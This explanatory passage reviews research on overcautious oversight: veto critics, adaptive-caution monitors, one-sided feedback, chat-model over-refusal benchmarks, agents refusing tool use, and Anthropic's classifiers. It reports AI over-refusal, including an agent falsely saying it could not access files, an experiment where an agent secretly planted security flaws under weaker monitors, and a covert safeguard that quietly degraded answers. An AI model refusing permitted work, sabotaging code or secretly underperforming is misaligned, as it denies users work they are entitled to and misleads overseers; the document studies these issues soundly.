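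The good rewards suggest that the critic didn't severely hamper the agents. But the main results measure failures and reward, not how many vetoed actions would have been safe. They also don't separate the effect of the vetoes from the effect of the limit on training.

The formula suggests that the critic's caution could reinforce itself, because actions it vetoes don't enter the record. If the agent keeps proposing an action half the time while the action's share of the record shrinks from 10% to 1%, the amount added to its estimated risk grows from 4α to 49α. Training counters this by teaching the agent to stop proposing the action, which removes the increase in estimated risk but also the chance of finding out that the action was safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues didn't test for this loop.

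### Adjusting caution to a target rate

A designer could instead decide how many violations are acceptable and let the overseer adjust its caution to match. Overman and Bayati do this in the method that extends attainable utility preservation to several overseers. A main agent proposes a few actions and gives each a usefulness score U. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

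U − λΔ,

where Δ adds up, over all the overseers, the absolute difference between an overseer's score for the action and its score for a safe fallback. After each round the weight changes to

λ + η(ℓ − τ),

where ℓ is 1 if the chosen action caused a violation and 0 otherwise, τ is the target violation rate and η is the size of the adjustment.

With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a quiet round lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 quiet rounds to offset one violation. With a target of 1%, it takes 99. With a target of zero, λ never falls, so every violation makes the system permanently stricter.

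Rounds in which the fallback runs also count as quiet, because the method assumes that the fallback never causes a violation. Suppose λ has become so high that the system always chooses the fallback. It then falls a little each round until the system tries something else. Overman and Bayati prove that after n rounds the average violation rate is at most

τ + ((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1)/n,

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ_max is the weight at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ_max − λ_0 is 3, the limit for a 5% target is 16% after 100 rounds and 6% after 1,100. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

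The main experiment used 300 real software problems. For each, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the fallback.

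| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to most of its targets, but it gave up a lot of useful work to do so. A perfect overseer would choose the thorough patch in the 45% of cases where it was clean and the fallback in the rest. If the flaws don't affect whether a patch solves the problem, that overseer would solve about 20% of the problems without letting any flaws through. The real system solved that many only when it let flaws through in 21% of cases.

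The formula for Δ may explain part of this loss. It uses absolute differences, so a patch that the reviewers consider cleaner than the fallback gets the same penalty as one they consider worse by the same amount.

A simpler version of the experiment gives a clearer measure of false blocks, because the system could decline a task. About 30% of the tasks came with a flawed patch, and every task also came with two clean ones. With a target of 5%, the system declined 66.5% of the tasks, so it must have declined more than a third of all tasks even though none of their patches had a planted flaw. With a target of 20%, it declined only 21.1% of the tasks, but it stopped 33% of the flawed patches, compared with 79% at the 5% target.

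Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text adventure games whose choices can involve lying, stealing or violence. In one game, a target of 10% cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward it earned without oversight.

The advantage of adjusting λ is clearest when the danger changes. In a small simulated world, an agent crosses a field where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and harms any that it steps on. In winter, the agent with a fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row, visited 19 cells and harmed 19 animals. The agent with an adjustable λ waited at most 12 steps and visited 36 cells, but harmed 55 animals. In summer, it did less harm than the agent with a fixed λ. With both versions set to break the rule about equally often over the whole year, the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62.

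A target rate corrects an overseer that has become too strict, but it does so by allowing violations. If the agent is dangerous, the system keeps loosening its oversight until about a fraction τ of the agent's actions cause harm. That is tolerable for minor faults. For a rare disaster, setting a target above zero means accepting that the disaster will happen, and Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to such cases. The method also needs someone to report after each round whether a violation occurred, although they show that it can handle late or noisy reports.

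### Filters that learn only from what they accept

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. This one-sided feedback can make a filter stricter over time, even when its objective weights both kinds of mistake correctly.

Suppose a lender earns 10 when a customer repays a loan and loses 90 when a customer defaults. It should lend when the chance of default is below 10%. In one group of applicants the true chance is 5%, so lending to them earns 5 per loan on average. The lender starts with a guess equivalent to having seen one default in 15 loans and updates it after each new loan.

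| Applicant | Estimated risk before | Decision | What the lender sees | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 = 6.7% | Lend | Repaid | 1/16 = 6.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | Lend | Repaid | 1/17 = 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | Lend | Default | 2/18 = 11.1% |
| 4 | 11.1% | Refuse | Nothing | 11.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | Refuse | Nothing | 11.1% |

The lender refuses everyone in the group from the fourth applicant on, so its estimate stays at 11.1% forever. If the lender could see that applicants 4, 5 and 6 would all have repaid, its estimate would fall to 9.5% and it would lend again.

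A default on any of the first five loans pushes the estimate to 10% or more. If the true risk is 5%, the chance of at least one default in five loans is about 23%. A lender with 100 such groups would therefore close about 23 of them almost immediately, although all 100 are profitable. Later bad luck could close more, and none would reopen. If the lender underestimates a group's risk, it keeps lending, and the defaults correct the estimate. Because an overestimate that closes a group is never corrected, the share of applicants the lender accepts can only go down.

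The lender comes to refuse more groups over time, even though its objective does not favor excessive refusal. Adding a penalty for intervening would not solve this, because the lender already counts the profit it loses by refusing a good customer. The drift stops once the lender has stopped lending to every group that bad luck could lead it to refuse. A statistical model that shares information between groups may also lead the lender to resume lending to a group if similar applicants elsewhere repay their loans.

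Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called this problem "apple tasting" in a 2000 paper. A learner has to accept or reject each item, and it finds out whether an item was good only by accepting it. They count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately because the learner sees only its wrong acceptances.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2021) shows that common statistical models can settle on the wrong answer under one-sided feedback unless they correct for it. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies neural networks. It describes a lender whose model stops improving because the lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender's losses keep growing for as long as it operates.

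One-sided feedback also makes a filter hard to evaluate. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to grant bail. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial, so the court's records can't show directly whether an algorithm would have decided better.

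Their solution uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. Researchers take the lenient judge's cases and have the algorithm jail the riskiest of the released defendants until only 80% of all the defendants in those cases are released. They then compare how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. The comparison is fair only if both judges receive similar cases, and it doesn't cover defendants whom even the lenient judge would have kept in jail.

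### The price of finding out

The simplest remedy is to accept a few rejected cases at random. If the lender in the example accepts 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it will make three more loans to the closed group after about 60 applicants. There is an 86% chance that all three customers will repay and the group will reopen. If the group's true risk is 30% instead, each trial loan loses 20 on average, and the total loss of 60 is small for information the lender can use for years.

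The lender can use its trials more carefully by being optimistic, which means subtracting a margin from its estimate of the risk. The margin shrinks as data accumulates. With a margin of 0.1/√n after n loans, the estimate of 11.1% after three loans falls to about 5.3%, so the lender continues. After 100 loans and 30 defaults, the margin is only 1 percentage point and the lender refuses. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano use a margin of this kind, based on how uncertain the model is. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues achieve a similar effect with a neural network. Their method temporarily adds the new applicants to the training data as if they had repaid, retrains the network and lends if the network then approves them. With enough contrary data, the pretended repayments hardly change the network's output.

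Both remedies get information by allowing some misses. Suppose a learner would make at most M mistakes on T cases if it always learned the right answer, and it accepts at random a share r of the cases it would otherwise reject. It discovers a wrong rejection only when it accepts the case, so it makes about 1/r wrong rejections for each one it learns from. In the worst case, it makes about M/r wrong rejections and rT wrong random acceptances. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best share is √(M/T). For M = 10 and T = 10,000, the learner should accept about 3% of the cases it would otherwise reject, and the two kinds of mistake together number at most about 630.

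If a wrong acceptance is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best share falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.03%. The learner would then accept at most about three rejected cases out of 10,000. The limit on wrong rejections rises to more than 30,000, which exceeds the number of cases, so it has no effect. Because wrong acceptances are so much worse, the learner is right to almost stop correcting its false blocks.

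*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies how to limit the losses from exploration by requiring that an agent's total performance while it explores stay at least as good as that of a known baseline policy. A lender can do this by using the profit from safe loans to pay for trial loans. However, the limit applies to a running total, and a single catastrophe can do more harm than an overseer's accumulated gains could ever offset.

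Testing an action can also take too many trials. To be 95% confident that an action's risk is below some level p, an overseer needs about 3/p trials without any harm. For the lender's threshold of 10%, that is about 30 loans. The earlier overseer that guards against a harm of 1,000,000 has a threshold of 0.00002, so it would need about 150,000 trials. If the action's real risk were equal to the threshold, those trials would cause three disasters on average. An overseer that guards against catastrophes therefore has to learn about blocked actions without running them for real, such as through simulation or human review.

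## Chat models that refuse harmless requests

The overseers in the earlier examples are separate from the agents they watch. In a chat model, developers usually train the overseer into the model, so the network that writes the answers also learns when to refuse. The intervention is a refusal, and a false block is an over-refusal, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered. Some companies also run separate classifiers around their models, and a user may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier stopped a request.

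### How harmlessness training rewarded evasion

Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two replies to a request, a person picks one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The chat model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained chat models for both helpfulness and harmlessness. To collect data on harmlessness, the company asked crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two replies. Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

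The paper's explanation is that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Because the workers had marked only the worst replies, the data also gave little guidance on better ones, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

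A chat model rewarded only for harmlessness is like an overseer with no penalty for intervening. If a reply scores 1 when it is harmless and 0 when it is harmful, refusing always scores 1, while an answer with a probability p of being harmful scores 1 − p on average. If an answer also scores w for being helpful, the model should refuse only when p is greater than w. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which has much the same effect as raising w.

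In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured the incentive to refuse. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, the harmlessness part or both, then tested whether each model gave a higher score to an answer or to a refusal.

| Training data | Preferred the answer to a safe request | Preferred the refusal of an unsafe request |
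|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

A chat model trained on the harmlessness scores alone would lose reward by answering almost any of these safe requests. Mixing the data helped, but reward models trained on the mixture still scored the refusal higher for more than a third of the requests. Larger reward models may do better. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered a small reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but a large model's by only 1.5%.

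In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that is harmless without being evasive. They write that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and that after one objectionable request their earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Their method replaces human judgements of harm with written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own replies according to these principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of replies using one of 16 principles at a time, and its choices are combined with human judgements of helpfulness to train the reward model.

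They also told the crowdworkers who evaluated the results that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. Under this new instruction, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old human data fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model had become more and more evasive, which the old instruction would have rewarded.

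The new model was almost never evasive, and it was less harmful than the older models at the same level of helpfulness. With too much training, however, it began to score well in another way, by being overly harsh or adding stock phrases, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory replies seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this from reading the replies and didn't measure it.

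### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also has 200 unsafe questions, most of which differ from a safe one by only a few words, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

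With its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), Meta's chat model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models over-refuse because they are too sensitive to certain words. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions in which the setting, such as a video game, made a violent phrase harmless.

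*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such questions. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that still sound dangerous. One was how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each request was safe. The final set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also has 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

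In a check against experts, the voting models passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Since most of the rewritten prompts were harmless, Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the prompts that passed are actually harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that models refuse also selects the harmful ones that slipped through. A small share of the refusals counted as over-refusal on that subset may therefore be correct.

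Current models rarely refuse the safe questions in XSTest, the oldest of these tests, but they still refuse many similar harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

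The same paper shows how easily a test can miscount refusals. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who assessed the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model could not have prevented most of these refusals.

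Results also vary widely between tests of the same subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts, though the test had only 12 such prompts, each run five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing, even among the riskier prompts. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which covers laboratory procedures in biology, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The tests used different models and prompts, so they don't show that Anthropic fixed over-refusal between versions. Refusal rates can also change with the framing of the same prompts. Amazon Nova Pro's overall rate on *RefusalBench* rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing.

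### The same sentence in different tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for the cause inside the network. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, harmless tasks that involve sensitive text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas at home. The model often refused such tasks, even though translating the question doesn't explain how to make the gas. The main analysis uses 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from judging the sentiment of a text.

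Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a request. Maskey and colleagues averaged these separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction", and removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less. Maskey and colleagues compared this general correction with one fitted to each task.

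| Correction | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Remove the general refusal direction | 20% | 25% |
| Correct for each task | 30% | 0% |

The general correction acts like a higher refusal threshold for every request, and it removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. The task-specific correction removed all the mistaken refusals, which supports the paper's view that over-refusal depends on the task and has no single internal cause. But it also removed more than half of the correct refusals. The sample is small, and larger models may work differently.

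### Agents that refuse to use their tools

Over-refusal can do more damage in an agent, because one refused step can stop a whole task. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. They gave the models 97 harmless tasks and examined the first step of each, before the agent had read any outside content.

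| Model and defence | Valid first action | Refusal | Malformed output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
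| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao summarise this as defended models failing at the first step on 47–77% of tasks, against 3% for undefended ones. That range leaves out Meta SecAlign, which failed on only 5.2%, and it combines two problems. The SecAlign models refused. Asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool to do so. The StruQ models mostly produced commands the software could not read, which is a loss of skill rather than excessive caution.

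Models that failed at the first step could sometimes still complete the task. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step 77% of the time but completed 80.4% of its tasks because it could try again. Mistral with SecAlign completed almost none. All of these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading agents.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), by the same two researchers, uses these results to argue that refusal is the wrong tool for agents. Withholding a harmful text prevents the harm, but whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which may not appear in anything the model reads. Refusal is also all or nothing, when the safe course is often to do the task with narrower permissions. The paper proposes that software outside the model check each action against the user's permissions.

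Li and Zhao's argument about missing information is persuasive, but they go further and claim that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe. Meta SecAlign's results show at least that such training doesn't have to make an agent much less useful. It is also unclear how often a check outside the model would block harmless actions, which Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem.

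Newer agents also lean towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models proceed with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of cases where they should have held back.

### Rewarding the answer instead of the decision

An objective can discourage over-refusal by penalizing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safe completions, which do this by scoring the content of the reply. OpenAI's earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Another OpenAI method, rule-based rewards, breaks the safety policy into clauses and uses them to give the model more detailed feedback.

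With safe completions, the reward for a reply is

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe or clear violation gets s = 0, and borderline, less serious ones get something in between. A reply can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The scores for a request that could serve good or bad purposes might look like this:

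| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A bare refusal, once the safest reply, is now among the worst. However, the formula also gives a severe violation zero, the same as a useless reply. Suppose full instructions have a 30% chance of scoring s = 0 and otherwise score 1. Their expected reward is 0.7, so the formula favors them over the general guidance, however terrible the harm would be. Once s reaches zero, greater harm doesn't reduce the reward any further, so safety depends on a policy and a grader that leave the model little doubt about what counts as a violation.

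Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which it trained with safe completions. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Safe replies, refusal training | Safe replies, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
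|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different safety training | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The first comparison is better evidence because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. In the first comparison, the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Safe completions therefore made the model more helpful without making it less safe overall. However, automated grading of about 9,000 prompts found slightly more violations on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were less serious.

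It is less clear how much the method reduced over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose only a little on benign prompts but by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from better refusals, which explained the danger or suggested something safer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only to make refusals more constructive. It does not change which requests are refused, so users with harmless requests can still be refused, though more helpfully.

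In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that failing to help usually has downsides, even when it is justified, and that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. Refusing always satisfies the constitution's hard constraints, but Anthropic warns that refusing too much has serious downsides. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply for the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, which is the threshold c/L expressed in words. The constitution affects Claude only through training, so it is evidence of what Anthropic wants, not of how often Claude refuses.

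### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

Some people disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, and a model that answers everything that looks harmless will answer those too. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 gave the full electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. By this argument, a model that catches disguised requests has to turn away some honest people.

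In OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts but also became less safe. Many defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) also made models refuse considerably more harmless prompts.

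A newer test of agents suggests the opposite. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models through long tasks in which simulated users reworded refused requests or claimed to have permission. Five of the models show the range of results.

| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 12% |
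| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error is about 0.87, so models that let more harm through also tended to refuse more legitimate work. Making a given model stricter still reduces the harm it lets through at the expense of more refusals of legitimate work, but a model that is better at telling requests apart makes fewer errors of both kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra show the trade-off, since each did better than the other on one measure, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better than either on both.

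A model can also start refusing harmless requests without becoming safer. Li and Zhao tested Llama 3 on 289 attacks, many of them disguised, and 61 harmless technical texts that contained words like "bypass" and "override". The undefended model refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. After training with the SecAlign defense, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless texts. They conclude that the training taught the model to react to suspicious words, which are common in technical writing but missing from disguised attacks.

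The argument for accepting over-refusal is much stronger when honest and dishonest people would send the same message. GPT-5 withheld the electrical details that o3 had given, and it would presumably withhold them from a licensed firework technician who asked in the same words. If misuse would do enough harm, the model is right to refuse everyone who sends that message, even when misuse is rare.

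## The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

A company can also put the overseer outside the chat model, so that a block doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. Anthropic surrounds its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and can stop the answer. The classifiers around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic said at the launch that it had chosen to accept this.

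### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the method, which is meant to stop universal jailbreaks. These get a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field such as chemical weapons. The developers write a constitution for the classifiers, here a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes sample requests and answers for each category, and the classifiers learn from these.

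One classifier checks the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each word or part of a word, the chance that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the classifier stops the answer. A long answer therefore gives the classifier many chances to block it by mistake, and the classifier can't undo a block.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could break it. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype would have been of little use to customers, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first when they designed it and set its thresholds.

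For the next version, they expanded the list of harmless content. They also chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising false blocks by no more than 0.5 percentage points on a set of real conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. Like the fixed share of answered cases in Franc and colleagues' analysis, these limits discourage refusal without assigning it a penalty.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

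The drop from 44% to 0.38 points is partly due to an easier task, since the later version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the resulting classifier had a false-block rate of about 1.74% and stopped more of a sample of the original attacks than the prototype had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prototype because the participants had not designed those attacks to beat the new classifier. Even so, most of the prototype's refusals seem to have added nothing to safety.

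### A cheap check before a careful one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that Anthropic published in January 2026. It works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model produces anyway as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute, so it can check every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model scores the request and answer together, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores.

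The two stages can have different thresholds because their false alarms have different consequences. The probe can't refuse a request by itself, and its false alarms only trigger a second check, so the developer can set it to react to slight suspicion. The second stage is more accurate but too expensive to run on everything, so it reads only the cases the probe flags.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the second stage, and the system flagged about five for refusal. A probe that refused everything above its threshold would have refused all 550. The design's weakness is that the second stage checks only the exchanges the probe sends it, so it can't catch what the probe misses.

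Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the resulting refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 paper, which came from different traffic and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of four designs shows a smaller improvement.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
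|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Having the classifier read the request and the answer together roughly halved refusals. Adding a first stage barely changed them but helped make the system much cheaper to run. The main benefit of two stages is therefore that a company can afford a more accurate classifier without relying on a less accurate one to decide what to refuse. The last design had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, although that rate is based on only one discovered weakness, and it refused slightly more than the two designs above it.

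### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Fable's classifiers cover much more than weapons. They react to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In software that other developers build on Claude Fable 5, a request that triggers a classifier fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's safety report on the two models, the *System Card* (2026).

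In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and planned to work on precision afterwards.

The 5% counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges, so it isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% of exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a block, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 exchanges would contain at least one. Some of the sessions in the 5% presumably contained harmful requests, so the figure isn't a rate of false blocks either.

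Falling back to a weaker model is a milder intervention than refusing, so it can be justified at a lower chance of misuse. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 10 to a user, an answer from Opus is worth 8, and misuse would do harm of 100,000. A refusal loses the user 10 and removes the risk, so it is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 0.01%. A fallback loses the user only 2. If Opus is a fifth as useful to an attacker as Fable, the fallback removes four-fifths of the risk and is worthwhile above 0.0025%.

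The milder intervention therefore justifies a stricter filter, and a fallback rate that looks high may be reasonable. But the calculation is for an average user, and a biologist whose problem only Fable can solve loses nearly the full 10.

Anthropic justifies such wide filters by the size of the possible harm. In one exercise in the system card, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists, which suggests that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

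Requests from scientists and attackers often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. If the harm is large enough, the rule for a single decision supports blocking both kinds of request.

### The safeguard users could not see

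The original system card also disclosed a safeguard against using Fable to develop frontier language models, the most advanced ones. The safeguard targeted work such as designing the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

According to the original passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this safeguard would not be visible, and Fable would continue to answer less effectively instead of falling back to another model. The methods, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

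Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried for people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

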